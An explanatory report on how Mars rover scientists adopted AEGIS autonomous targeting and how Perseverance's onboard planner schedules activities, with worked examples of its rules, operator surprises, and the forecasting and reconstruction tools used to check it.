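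The researchers in these studies recorded how team members reasoned, communicated and reached agreement, but did not measure whether a shared understanding made people's predictions more accurate. Sarter and Woods tested pilots' predictions directly, and a rover team could try something similar. Before the downlink, each member would separately write down which activities they thought the rover had run and when, and the team would then compare the answers with telemetry. If the answers matched one another but not the telemetry, the members would share a misunderstanding or would have worked from the same wrong information. If the answers differed widely, the team would know that its members had agreed on the plan but expected different things to happen that day.

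## How scientists came to use a rover that picks its own targets

On the Spirit and Opportunity mission, scientists had to justify each observation to their colleagues before a rover made it. In 2010, Opportunity began to choose some targets without that discussion, using JPL software called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science). Curiosity and Perseverance now use AEGIS after many drives. Scientists cannot know which rock it will pick, because nobody has yet seen the place where the rover will stop.

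### The hours after a drive

Curiosity's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at rock or soil up to seven metres away and analyses the light from the vaporised material to identify the elements in it. Each shot measures a spot less than a millimetre across, so the team needs images taken from the rover's current position to choose a precise target. After a drive, these images have not yet reached Earth. Raymond Francis, the lead system engineer for AEGIS, says in Government Executive's *The Mars Robot Making Decisions on Its Own* (2017) that drives often end in the middle of the day. The rover then has several hours of daylight left but no targets to measure.

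Before AEGIS, Curiosity's team used some of this time for blind targeting, in which the rover pointed ChemCam at a preset angle and measured whatever was there. Francis says in JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017) that the laser hit soil half the time, although the scientists were much more interested in rock.

### From an image to a target

Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, describe how AEGIS works on Curiosity:

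1. **Take an image.** The rover photographs the ground with its navigation cameras, in a direction the team has chosen.
2. **Find candidates.** A program called Rockster looks for sharp changes in brightness, which often mark the edge of a rock. It joins nearby pieces of edge and keeps those that form a closed outline.
3. **Measure their features.** For each outline, AEGIS calculates the brightness, size, shape and position of what lies inside.
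4. **Filter them.** It discards candidates outside set limits, such as those too far away for the laser, and any that overlap the rover.
5. **Rank them.** It gives each remaining candidate a score based on the features the scientists prefer.
6. **Point and measure.** It aims ChemCam at the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the winning outline, and the laser fires at a pattern of points there. The team can also ask for several of the top candidates.

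Scientists control the filtering and ranking through a group of settings called a profile. The score is a weighted sum:

*f* = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

Each *x* is a measured feature. Its α is +1 if the scientists prefer high values and −1 if they prefer low ones, and its β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the feature matters.

Suppose size and brightness both run from 0 to 1, and scientists want large, bright rocks but give brightness half the weight of size. Rock A has size 0.8 and brightness 0.3, so it scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.95. Rock B has size 0.6 and brightness 0.9, so it scores 1.05, and the rover measures rock B. If the scientists ask for dark rocks instead, the brightness term becomes negative. Rock A then scores 0.65 and rock B scores 0.15, so the rover measures rock A.

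AEGIS finds rocks by their closed outlines rather than recognising them as a geologist would, so it can mistake a small crater or a patch of soil for a rock. It also sometimes includes a rock's shadow as part of the rock. The measured brightness depends on shade and the angle of the Sun as well as on the rock's surface. Operators usually choose strict settings for Rockster, which miss some real rocks but produce fewer false detections. Scientists will therefore predict AEGIS's choices better if they think of it as ranking outlines by a few visible properties than if they think of it as "finding interesting rocks".

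### Correcting the aim at a target people chose

AEGIS has a second mode in which people choose the target and the software only corrects the aim. Without that correction, the team can select the right mineral vein and still miss it, because veins in Martian rock are often less than five millimetres wide. According to JPL, the aim of the rover's mast is typically uncertain by about two milliradians, or a centimetre at a distance of five metres.

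In this mode, the rover takes a close-up through ChemCam's telescope, finds the feature that best fits the team's description, and shifts the aim onto it. Francis, Estlin and colleagues report in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* that this adds 90 to 100 seconds, compared with four to eight minutes for choosing a target in a navigation image. Curiosity's team used this mode only twice in the first year.

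Francis compared AEGIS to cruise control, which manages a car's speed while the driver decides where to go. The comparison fits aim correction well, because the scientists know what they want to hit and can easily see whether the laser hit it. It fits target selection less well, because the software also decides which rock to measure.

### Use on three rovers

| Rover | Instrument | Introduction | Targets chosen by 11 May 2026 |
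|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Panoramic camera | Uploaded December 2009, first complete run March 2010 | Not included in JPL's count |
| Curiosity | ChemCam | Installed October 2015, routine use from May 2016 | 596 |
| Perseverance | SuperCam, ChemCam's successor | First used May 2022, adjustable settings from February 2023 | 293 |

The best-known result comes from the first 11 months of routine AEGIS use on Curiosity, when the team ran the software 54 times. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis et al., 2017) reports that over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, AEGIS selected the "most desired target material" more than 93 percent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24 percent for blind targeting. *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (Yirka, 2017) identifies that material as outcrop, which is bedrock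 exposed at the surface.

The 93 percent is therefore the share of choices that were the right kind of material. Popular Science's *The Curiosity rover and other spacecraft are learning to think for themselves* reported it as how often AEGIS chose the target a human would have chosen, which is a much stronger claim. An image may contain many pieces of outcrop, and choosing any of them counts as a success, even one a geologist would have passed over. The result shows that AEGIS is far better at targeting outcrop on request than pointing at a fixed angle is, but not that it has a geologist's judgement.

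AEGIS continued to outperform blind targeting after its first year. Over roughly the first four years on Curiosity, JPL gives success rates of more than 86 percent for AEGIS and less than 20 percent for blind targeting. Both rates are lower than in the first year, possibly because the rover had reached ground with less outcrop. ChemCam's average also rose from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol after AEGIS arrived, an increase of 22 percent. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AEGIS caused all of this increase, but it did add measurements at times when the team could not aim the instrument.

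Some of these measurements changed what the scientists did next. On sol 1612, ChemCam measured its highest chlorine concentration on a target AEGIS selected. On sol 1662, another AEGIS target was unusually rich in phosphorus, manganese and iron, and the team followed up both findings. On Perseverance's sol 910, an AEGIS target gave SuperCam its first detection of silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system in Jezero crater.

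AEGIS had picked these targets by appearance, without any information about their chemistry. The finds are good evidence for measuring more rocks, but weaker evidence that the software chooses them well. The software is also poorly suited to finding things nobody has told it to look for. In *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images*, Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues tested Rockster on an old grey navigation image from Curiosity that contained two large meteorites. Rockster detected neither as a candidate, though even people find them hard to see in that image. In a colour image of the same scene, the meteorites stood out clearly, and the programs that ranked candidates by novelty selected them.

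Perseverance's team has come to depend more on AEGIS. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a drive of 2.44 kilometres over 83 sols, from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel. The team included AEGIS in 45 of its 48 plans. Along the way, SuperCam made its standard laser measurement on 112 targets. People chose half of them and AEGIS chose the other half. In 12 of the plans, AEGIS chose every target.

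Scientists have kept using AEGIS. It had chosen 170 targets for Perseverance by late September 2024 and chose another 123 by May 2026, a steady pace of about six a month. On Curiosity, it has averaged about five a month over ten years.

### Learning what the software would pick

Before sending AEGIS to Opportunity, its developers tuned it on 246 images chosen to cover the kinds of ground that both older rovers had met. It still produced some unexpected choices on Mars. Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, list the first 16 runs. In ten of them, AEGIS detected mostly or only rocks. In two, it correctly found no target because the image showed mainly soil, and in another it ran out of time. In the remaining three, its top choice was not a rock:

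| Sol | What the team asked for | What AEGIS picked | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2204 | Large targets | Compressed soil in the rover's own tracks | The drive had stopped early, in the middle of a turn, so tracks were in view |
| 2325 | Dark targets | Cable pulls on the rover's deck | They stuck out slightly beyond the area the software was told to ignore |
| 2428 | Dark targets | A tiny false target near the horizon | The settings allowed very small candidates |

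AEGIS had followed its rules in all three cases. None of the images contained significant rocks, so the software ranked whatever outlines remained. The team changed the settings after the second and third cases to prevent similar choices. The first choice was less clearly a mistake, because scientists had previously made discoveries in soil disturbed by a rover's wheels.

On Curiosity, the developers tested AEGIS over several months, gradually allowing it to do more, and trained the scientists before releasing it for routine use. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) explains that the team can keep many profiles for different scientific goals and adjust them when the rover reaches new terrain. Perseverance's team has seldom needed to make such changes. For long periods it has used the default profile, which favours light-toned outcrop because bedrock in the rover's area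 is usually lighter than the loose material around it. Keeping the same profile probably makes the software easier to learn, because the scientists see the same preferences applied to one scene after another.

They could learn its typical mistakes in the same way. Where there is no outcrop and the loose rocks are few, small and dark, the default profile tends to select a patch of pale soil between them, because Rockster has outlined the patch and the patch is bright. This happens more often where the soil looks rough, perhaps because rough soil gives Rockster more edges to join. A scientist who knows this can tell from orbital images of the ground ahead when to expect more soil measurements.

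One failure involved two kinds of autonomy. Perseverance had chosen its own path to a destination and stopped on a slope that tilted its cameras upward. The image for AEGIS faced west, with the Sun in the frame. AEGIS found very few candidate targets in the poor light and rejected them all because it could not estimate their distance reliably. Even someone who understood AEGIS perfectly might not have predicted this, because it depended on where the driving software would stop the rover and at what angle. For the rest of that series of drives, the team chose a direction for the AEGIS image that was less likely to end up facing west.

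Newer features have given operators more to remember. Perseverance can select a target and measure it later, even after the rover has slept. If the wheels or arm move between selection and measurement, the earlier safety checks may no longer hold, so the software cancels the measurement. Operators have to keep such movements out of that part of the plan, or they will lose the observation even though nothing has malfunctioned.

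### Why scientists took it up

Some scientists hesitated at first, although they did not have to give up any targets to AEGIS. Francis recalled that some felt the mission existed to give scientists a view of Mars and that computers should not make such decisions. He replied that "AEGIS is running during periods when humans can't do this job at all." Olivier Gasnault, who led ChemCam's science operations, likewise said in *Curiosity Mars rover can choose laser targets on its own* (2016) that AEGIS complemented the existing ways of using the instrument and replaced none of them.

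This argument is weaker for Perseverance, which has to cover long distances. In some plans, driving leaves the team less time to study targets it has chosen before the rover moves on, and AEGIS partly makes up for the lost observations. Driving causes the shortage, but having AEGIS may make it easier to accept a plan with few or no targets chosen by people.

The scientists also kept control of the criteria for selecting targets. They could tell the rover to look for pale outcrop within range of the laser, though they could not choose the particular rock. If the result disappointed them, they could change the settings without having to persuade JPL to rewrite the flight software.

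A poor choice also did little harm. When AEGIS picked soil, the team still received a usable measurement of soil, which SuperCam's scientists sometimes request anyway. The observation used some energy, data and a few minutes of the rover's afternoon. The serious risks were that the laser might hit the rover or the telescope might point at the Sun. AEGIS rules out such targets itself, and the rover's other software checks every command again. On Perseverance, AEGIS has never triggered those protections. An onboard planner is harder to justify, because one of its choices can affect the rest of the day.

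Finally, scientists could check each choice for themselves, and few other automated decisions on a spacecraft are so easy for a non-programmer to judge. The rover returns the image AEGIS used, and the instrument takes close-ups of the rock before and after the laser fires. Images published by JPL outline the rejected candidates in blue and the retained ones in red, with the chosen target shaded green. A geologist can see at a glance whether the target is outcrop and whether there was something better next to it.

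The measurements also helped Curiosity's team choose targets the next morning. If a site had three types of rock and AEGIS had already measured one, the team could concentrate on the other two. *Incorporating AEGIS autonomous science into mars science laboratory rover mission operations* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the mission adapted its procedures and exploration strategies to the software.

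### Use is not trust

People can adopt a system without trusting it. Trust here means relying on the software to choose well when a bad choice would have consequences. AEGIS mostly runs when the laser would otherwise be idle, so a scientist who thought its choices mediocre could still sensibly include it in every plan. The four features that made AEGIS easy to adopt also make its adoption weak evidence of trust.

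Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the software. Francis and Tara Estlin, who led the AEGIS project, are listed first on the main papers about its use, and their co-authors include leaders of the ChemCam and SuperCam teams. They know the system best and report its failures in useful detail, but a colleague who dislikes it is unlikely to tell them first. Other accounts support the claim that teams use it. *Mission Overview and Scientific Contributions from the Mars Science Laboratory Curiosity Rover* lists autonomous targeting among the valuable abilities the mission had not anticipated. Matthew Brand, an engineer for both laser instruments, described the SuperCam team in 2023 as eager to expand its use. In February 2024, a NASA update on Curiosity's plans mentioned an AEGIS run as an ordinary scheduled item.

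The recorded reasons for leaving AEGIS out of a plan are practical, not based on distrust. Curiosity's team skips it when the battery is low or the rover already has too much data to send. Perseverance's team skips it when energy is very short or another activity needs the time after a drive. These reasons suggest that the teams consider an AEGIS measurement worth having if there is room, but will give it up for something they want more.

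Hit rates don't show whether scientists can predict what AEGIS will choose, because they measure only the choices themselves. Researchers could test this by showing scientists a navigation image with the current profile and asking them to mark the rock AEGIS would select and, separately, the one they would prefer. Accurate predictions would show that a scientist understood the software, and agreement between the two marks would show whether its choices were ones the scientist wanted. A scientist might understand AEGIS well and therefore not trust it on rough soil.

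The strongest sign of trust came when Perseverance's team used data from targets chosen by AEGIS to decide whether to stay at a site. The SuperCam data showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the rover drove on without taking a sample. If AEGIS had picked an unrepresentative rock, the team could have left something valuable behind. But the scientists also had images before they decided, so they could judge for themselves whether the rock was typical of the site.

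## How Perseverance's onboard planner decides, and where it surprises people

Unlike AEGIS, Perseverance's onboard planner makes decisions about the whole sol, and each activity uses time, energy or equipment that another may need. Its rules are fairly simple and explain most of the surprises operators have reported.

### What the team sends

The team sends the rover a plan file containing up to 100 activities. For each one, the file gives:

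- the hours within which it may run, and whether it is mandatory or optional
- its priority, which sets the order in which the planner considers it
- an estimate of how long it will take and how much energy it will use
- the equipment it needs, so that two instruments do not try to use the mast at once
- the parts that must be warm, with tables for working out the heating
- any dependency on another activity.

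The team also sets limits for the whole plan, such as the minimum battery charge and the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over.

Parjan and Gaines describe several kinds of dependency. An activity may require another to have succeeded, to have finished whether or not it succeeded, or to have either finished or never entered the schedule. The choice of dependency matters when something goes wrong. In one ground test, they made activity A fail. The planner dropped activity C, which required A to succeed, but still ran D, which required only that C had finished or had not been scheduled. An operator who thought of D only as "after C" might have expected the planner to drop both.

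Another rule, which is easier to overlook, is that the planner treats a condition as unmet if it refers to an activity in neither the current plan nor the previous two. This includes the condition that the activity has not been scheduled, even though that condition is true.

### Placing one activity at a time

Gaines (2022), in *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner*, sets out how the software builds a schedule. It first enters the communication passes, which it cannot move, and any activities that are about to start. It then takes the remaining activities in order of priority and does the following for each:

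1. It starts with the hours the team has permitted and removes any times when the equipment is in use or a dependency is unmet.
2. It works out when heating must begin and how long it must continue.
3. It checks the energy. The rover uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, so the planner also has to schedule periods of sleep.
4. If a suitable time remains, it places the activity there, usually as early as possible. Otherwise it leaves the activity out.

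Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) explain in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that once the planner has placed an activity in the schedule it is building, it does not move or delete that activity to make room for another. Computer scientists call this a greedy method without backtracking. A planner that backtracks can undo earlier choices when a later activity does not fit, so it can find schedules that this one misses.

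JPL accepted that weakness because the rover's computer is slow. Its processor runs at 133 MHz, and about 90 software tasks share it (Gaines 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien 2025) gives a formula for the planner's running time that includes a term growing with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities multiplies that part of the work by eight.

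The designers saved computing time in two other ways. The planner treats the temperature as constant within intervals of about ten minutes, which reduces the number of heating times it has to test. It also considers only some of the activities at once and holds the others in a list called the hopper until earlier ones finish. All the mandatory activities have to be in the first group, or the planner might give their time and energy to optional ones.

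### Adjusting the schedule during the sol

The planner builds a new schedule when a plan takes effect, when the rover wakes and about once an hour while it stays awake. It also reschedules when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. Reich and Chien report between 5 and 55 of these scheduling cycles per sol, with a mean of about 16. The designers aimed to keep each cycle under 30 seconds, and in the first year the average was six seconds.

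Frequent rescheduling would interfere with other software. The planner has a higher priority than the program that finds a safe path during a drive, so it can hold up driving while it runs. The executive handles smaller changes by checking about once a second whether to start the next activity early or delay it. If the delay becomes too long, the executive cancels the start and the planner looks for another time.

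The executive can therefore change an activity's start time without a new schedule, so an operator who has seen the planner's latest schedule still has to allow for such changes.

### How one activity can crowd out another

Suppose two activities, P and Q, both need the rover's mast and so cannot overlap. P has the higher priority.

| Activity | May run between | Takes | Possible start times |
|---|---|---|---|
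| P | 12:00 and 14:00 | 40 minutes | 12:00 to 13:20 |
| Q | 12:00 and 12:45 | 30 minutes | 12:00 to 12:15 |

The planner considers P first and places it at 12:00, so the mast is busy until 12:40. Q has to start by 12:15, so the planner drops it. Both would have fitted if Q had run from 12:00 to 12:30 and P from 12:30 to 13:10. To find that schedule, the planner would have had to determine in advance that only P could wait, or move P after Q failed to fit.

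Running the planner again before noon gives the same result if nothing has changed. But if the morning is cold and the parts that P uses will not be warm until 12:30, the planner places P at 12:30 and then schedules Q at 12:00, provided Q needs no heating. Q could also run if P started at noon and finished by about 12:15, at least 25 minutes early. An operator who saw Q run on a cold day but not on a mild one might suspect a fault, although the planner had applied the same rules on both days.

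The team can save Q by giving it the higher priority or by not letting P start before 12:30. Setting priorities for a whole sol is harder. Gaines and colleagues point out that activities can vary in length and outcome, so the planner may have to apply the same priorities in very different situations. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) describes a ground scheduler that has the same core algorithm as the onboard planner and can simulate a plan before the team sends it. It also describes Crosscheck, a tool that shows why an activity did not fit.

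### Early starts and unexpected extras

The rule that put P at 12:00 causes the early starts that made the planner look "dumb" to some operators. The planner checks that an activity stays within the energy limits but does not search for the time that would use the least energy. Motors need longer heating in the cold morning, so an activity can use more energy at the earliest permitted time than it would later. The planner may also miss a chance to run two activities close together and heat their shared parts only once.

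Waldram lists several features of the flight software that the mission will not switch on. They include "preferred time", activities that expand to use spare resources, and groups of alternatives from which the planner chooses. Gaines and colleagues described the last two in their 2022 paper, before the planner entered service, so anyone who learned the software from that paper would expect behaviour that the rover does not have.

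Operators usually want drives to start early. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of the team that drives the rover and operates its arm. It reports that nearly all self-guided drives now start earlier than they would have under a master sequence. More than a dozen times, the rover began heating for a drive in the first second that a new plan allowed. The earlier starts and slightly later cut-off times together added nearly 800 metres of driving in the first year.

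Optional activities surprised people by running when the ground forecast showed too little energy for them. As in the earlier battery example, the planner was using the measured charge. The team leaves optional activities out of its energy budget because it knows the ground model is pessimistic. Hazelrig and colleagues jokingly list this practice under "Lie", since the team in effect hides the activities from its own power model.

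According to Verma and colleagues' figures, the team regularly predicted that the battery would fall to its permitted minimum, but the lowest charge it reached over a year was more than 12 percent above that level. By the third sol of a weekend plan, the difference was often 30 percent or more. The forecasts were pessimistic partly because the ground model represents a fluctuating power demand as a steady one, and partly because activities tend to finish early. In Chien's informal analysis, 96 percent of optional activities ran, so an operator could have predicted them well without the forecast by always expecting them to run.

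The spare energy also has the odd effect of sometimes keeping the rover awake with nothing to do. The battery charges while the rover sleeps, and if it would charge beyond its limit, the planner adds a period awake to use up some of the energy. Verma and colleagues estimate that in its first year the system saved about 10 percent of the generator's output, but about half of that was wasted this way. The wasted energy was more than twice what the rover used for driving.

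### Hidden heating margins and dropped activities

Gaines describes heating as by far the most complicated part of the planner. The planner has to account for hours when a part is already warm enough, hours when it is too cold to heat it properly, and heating that continues while the main computer sleeps. The plan people send shows only some of this work. In the first year, the rover's schedules contained more than 22,000 activities. Scientists and engineers had requested about 7,000 of them, and the rest presumably included heating and periods when the computer was awake.

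Hazelrig and colleagues report that limits in the existing software and hardware forced the developers to add workarounds to the heating calculations. These reduced the safety margins, sometimes below zero, in ways operators could not see, so the rover occasionally seemed to disobey the laws of physics. An operator who knew the correct temperature and the usual heating rate could still calculate the wrong start time because the planner was using a different margin. Operators had a similar problem with energy because the mission was still using three conflicting power models in March 2025.

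If an instrument takes a few minutes longer to heat than predicted, the rover can drop a whole activity. Suppose an observation may start between 10:00 and 10:10, and the tables predict that the instrument will be warm at 10:00. If warming takes 12 minutes longer, the instrument is ready at 10:12, after the last permitted start, so the rover drops the observation. Hazelrig and colleagues call these "nuisance" dropped activities.

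At first, operators had to guard against them by hand, which was tedious and hard to teach the whole team to do consistently. The planning software now does it for them. If a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the software adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes and starts heating sooner, which uses extra energy. Hazelrig and colleagues wanted to spare users from studying the flight software's behaviour, and automation is probably more reliable than asking every planner to remember a workaround. But it also gives people less reason to learn why a narrow window is risky, and they may later wonder why the rover woke so early.

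When the window is wide enough, the executive can save an activity by waiting. On sol 1250, near the coldest time of the Martian year, part of the robotic arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than the ground models or past experience suggested. The rover waited, then completed the arm activity and a later drive. Verma and colleagues estimate that this avoided two extra rounds of planning. Under the old method, the arm would have tried to move while too cold and stopped with a fault. Heating shortfalls had caused eight such failures between sols 142 and 777.

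The team also limits surprises by not sending plans with completely different possible outcomes. For example, nobody will plan a drive and return the next day to find that the rover drilled a rock instead. The planner starts the same kinds of command sequences that a master sequence would have started, and the rover applies the same safety checks that guard against human mistakes.

Hazelrig and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's failures can shake the confidence of experienced operators, who find them harder to recognise and fix than a simple command error. They write that this "sense of helplessness is only tolerated by the weight of benefit." The benefit was clear soon after the planner entered service. Attempts to collect a rock sample failed on sols 942 and 947, and each time the planner cancelled the heating and computer time that the remaining work would have needed, saving nearly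 40 percent of the battery's charge. The team could try again without spending a sol recharging first. It completed the sample on the third attempt, and the same three-sol plan had room for a drive of more than 300 metres.

### Why the incident counts differ

JPL engineers have published several different counts of ISAs, their incident reports:

| Number | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Moffi and colleagues, December 2024 | All of Simple Planner, including the ground tools and procedures |
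| 5 | Gaines, February 2025 | Flaws in the onboard planner's software during its first year |
| 6 | Reich and Chien, February 2025 | The onboard planner only |
| 25 | Waldram, March 2025 | All of Simple Planner, including the ground tools and procedures |

The 19 and the 25 are counts of the same kind, made a few months apart. Reich and Chien's six is lower because it leaves out problems on the ground. Waldram's six is a different count, which includes only reports of failed activities. The slides contain no explanation for why Gaines counted five flaws when Reich and Chien counted six reports.

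The 25 reports were among 159 for the whole mission since October 2023, and none made the team stop using Simple Planner. The rover had carried out 257 plans with it by late January 2025, or about ten plans for every related report. This ratio doesn't measure how often the rover surprised people because, as Waldram notes, far more of the reports concerned problems caught on the ground than problems on Mars. A harmless surprise may also go unreported. The slides give no comparable count from the years before the planner, so they cannot show whether surprises became more or less common.

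Reich and Chien argue that the small number of anomalies justifies the operators' trust. The low count is good evidence that the software is reliable, but operators could rely on it safely and still often mispredict what it will do.

JPL engineers wrote all these accounts, and most of them helped to build or introduce the system. They have detailed records and are frank about its faults, but they have a stake in its success. Verma and colleagues write as users, yet one of them, Stephen Kuhn, was among the planner's leading developers. No outside researcher appears to have interviewed the operators about the planner or tested their predictions.

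### The flight record

| Up to | Plans | Sols | Requested activities | Distance driven | Rock cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 7,810 | 13 km | 4 |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 11,864 | 17.4 km | 8 |
| December 2025 | More than 400 | More than 700 | More than 12,000 | More than 20 km | More than 10 |

The December figures come from Chien's summary for a talk in October 2026 and are the latest that JPL has published. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the rover's total distance as 42.3 kilometres by 11 December 2025, so the planner was in control for nearly half of it. The planner had completed 10,688 scheduling cycles by September 2025, still about 16 per sol.

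The team has gone back to a master sequence only in particular situations. It used one from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars and disrupted communication, and it uses one for flight software updates. Hazelrig and colleagues write that planning for a rover in safe mode also requires a master sequence. The radio fault that put Perseverance into safe mode on 30 October 2026 would therefore have returned control from the planner to a master sequence, although the planner had not caused the fault.

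## Predicting the rover's day and reconstructing it afterwards

When Perseverance ran on a master sequence, the plan fixed the time of each activity, so the team could tell from the plan when each one had run. With the onboard planner, the schedule on the rover can differ greatly from the one on the ground (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025, *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*). The team therefore forecasts the rover's activities before uplink, reconstructs them from telemetry afterwards, and can find surprises by comparing the two.

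### The forecast

Team members enter activities, permitted times and dependencies in COCPIT, the mission's planning tool. A ground scheduler called Copilot then arranges the activities into a full schedule, adding heating and the periods when the rover's computer is awake. Because Copilot shares the onboard planner's core algorithm, the team can often find out before uplink that an activity will not fit. The team has used Copilot since landing. At first the rover followed Copilot's wake-up and heating times as instructions, but those times are now only a forecast.

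Copilot also produces the rover's plan file, which the team runs through SSim, a simulator built from modules of the flight software. SSim checks the file, generates a schedule and simulates the sol, including the moments when the rover would revise its schedule. It starts from the rover's state in the latest telemetry and carries that state forward, because the telemetry may be many hours old when the new plan begins and the rover will have used energy and changed temperature since then.

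The mission considered SSim important enough that a problem with it could have halted the planner's introduction. The criteria for going back to master sequences, listed by Hazelrig and colleagues, included any SSim problem that left a gap in the checking of commands. Waldram also mentions SSim among the checks that caught problems on the ground.

The simulation still differs from the flight in three inputs:

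| Input | In SSim | On the rover | What the forecast can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of activities | Predicted | Actual | When the planner revises the schedule |
| Battery charge | Predicted | Estimated on board during the sol | Whether an activity has enough energy |
| Temperature | Predicted | Measured | When a part is warm enough to use |

SSim can therefore apply the planner's rules correctly and still forecast the wrong day, much as a pilot with a sound mental model can be misled by wrong information. The battery forecast is even less reliable because the mission has three conflicting power models, so two engineers could expect different charges from the same plan. Waldram names inconsistent power models as a contributing cause of some incident reports. Another cause was a mistake in the ground model's rules about which activities could run at the same time, which better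 predictions of temperature or charge would not have corrected.

### Many possible days or the likeliest one

JPL first intended to examine many versions of each day. Chi, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) chose priorities for a rover's activities using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied conditions. The simulations show which activities the planner would leave out if, say, a drive took longer than usual, and a search program uses the results to look for better priorities. In the earlier example of two activities that both needed the mast, such a search could find that the planner leaves out Q on mild days and give Q a higher priority. The method worked better than assigning priorities without simulation feedback. In 2019 JPL planned to use a similar search in Copilot so that the rover would carry out every mandatory activity.

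In the original approach, which Hazelrig and colleagues call "Simulate the Multiverse", the team would have simulated many outcomes and dealt with the bad ones before approving a plan. The team now simulates the most likely day, sends the plan and reacts to problems if they occur.

One reason for the change is that most days have a predictable layout. Even if some activities change order, a plan's dependencies, heating requirements and complexity limits restrict what can happen, as do the daylight, shared equipment and time windows mentioned earlier. The rover has other protections, including fault responses and flight software that resolves conflicting requests for equipment.

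Waldram puts the average time for preparing a plan at 6.5 hours, and this time constraint helps explain why the team does not send plans whose possible outcomes differ completely. Avoiding such plans also makes a single simulation more informative.

These are good reasons to expect the general layout to be right, but the details are harder to predict. Suppose a plan contains 20 activities, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of running close to its forecast time. All 20 would do so on only about 12 percent of sols, so even the best single forecast would usually be wrong about at least one activity.

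A single simulation also does not show how likely an outcome is. If an unwanted combination of events occurs on 2 percent of sols, a simulation of the most likely sol will not reveal it. A hundred randomly varied simulations would have an 87 percent chance of showing it at least once, if they accurately represented the variation on Mars. Over the 656 sols the planner had covered by September 2025, the team could expect to encounter it about 13 times.

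The team covers some of these cases with fixed rules. In an example from Chien, the rover takes an image before a drive that must start by a set time. If the image takes too long, the team could lose the whole drive. The ground tools can set a cut-off for the image that leaves enough time to stop it cleanly and still start the drive. The team then doesn't have to simulate every possible delay, but someone must already have recognised that this kind of delay is dangerous.

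Perseverance's team also had experience that a new mission would lack. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, explain that JPL dropped formal Monte Carlo testing of the planner because it could test the software on real plans and data from about 500 sols on Mars. They add that such testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. Daily forecasts may depend on experience in the same way, because a team that has just landed has mostly models, rather than 500 sols of watching its rover, to judge how a day is most likely to go.

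### Reconstructing what happened

After downlink, the team has to work out what the planner scheduled, what the rover did and why the two differ. JPL has built several tools for this.

The main evidence is a data product called PlanSummary, which Reich and Chien describe as a snapshot of the entire schedule, with the state of each activity and the conditions at the beginning and end. The planner considers many versions of a schedule in each scheduling cycle. Sending every step to Earth would use too much of the data link, so the team has to balance insight into the planner against other uses of the link.

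The telemetry covers past activity and, as Connell and colleagues note, also includes the rover's prediction for the rest of its schedule. If a downlink arrives partway through a plan, operators can therefore see what the planner had scheduled next, although the schedule may have changed since.

The SP Dashboard shows how these schedules change through the day. It accepts telemetry from both the rover and SSim, so operators can view the predicted and actual schedules in the same format. It also shows diagnostic data and the settings the team sent for each activity.

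A second tool, AutoRML, makes the as-run plan. It copies the team's original plan and changes the times to match the latest downlink. The result looks like the plans people already work with in COCPIT, so they can follow the rover's day without reading a series of schedules from telemetry. For the first six months or so, a specialist in the planner was responsible for producing the as-run plan.

Power engineers also use the as-run plan to calculate how much electricity the rover should have consumed. If they used the original plan, a difference from the measured consumption might mean only that the planner had moved an activity. The as-run plan includes such changes, so any remaining difference is better evidence of a problem with the hardware or the power model.

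The team also uses the as-run plan to give SSim the last known state of the schedule, which is the starting point for the next forecast. This keeps the forecast close to the rover's real state, but a mistake in the as-run plan could carry over into the next plan.

When the snapshots do not explain a decision, engineers can use a diagnostic tool called test_gen, which reruns the planner's scheduling code on the ground from the starting conditions recorded in flight. The code should make the same choices again, and engineers can trace every step and reconstruct the planner's calculations of energy, peak power and equipment use. The rover therefore needs to send only the inputs to a decision.

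A rerun shows why the planner made a choice, but not whether its inputs were right. If the planner dropped an observation because the predicted battery charge was too low, the rerun will show the energy check failing. Engineers still have to find out whether the battery was really low or the estimate was wrong.

### Tracing a dropped activity

The ground test by Parjan and Gaines in which the planner dropped activity C after A failed also shows how schedules can reveal a cause. Activity C required B to finish as well as A to succeed, and a test engineer had sent a command to make A fail. An operator who did not know about that command could investigate as follows:

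1. **Notice the absence.** The as-run plan shows that C did not run, but not why.
2. **Find when it disappeared.** C is present in the first schedule of the test and missing from the fourth, so the planner dropped it between them.
3. **Find what changed.** Activity A ended in failure during that interval.
4. **Check the conditions.** The plan allowed C to run only if A succeeded. Once A had failed, the planner could not schedule C, however much time and energy remained.
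5. **Confirm the explanation.** A rerun of the scheduling code should show the planner rejecting C because of this condition, and not because of energy or heating.
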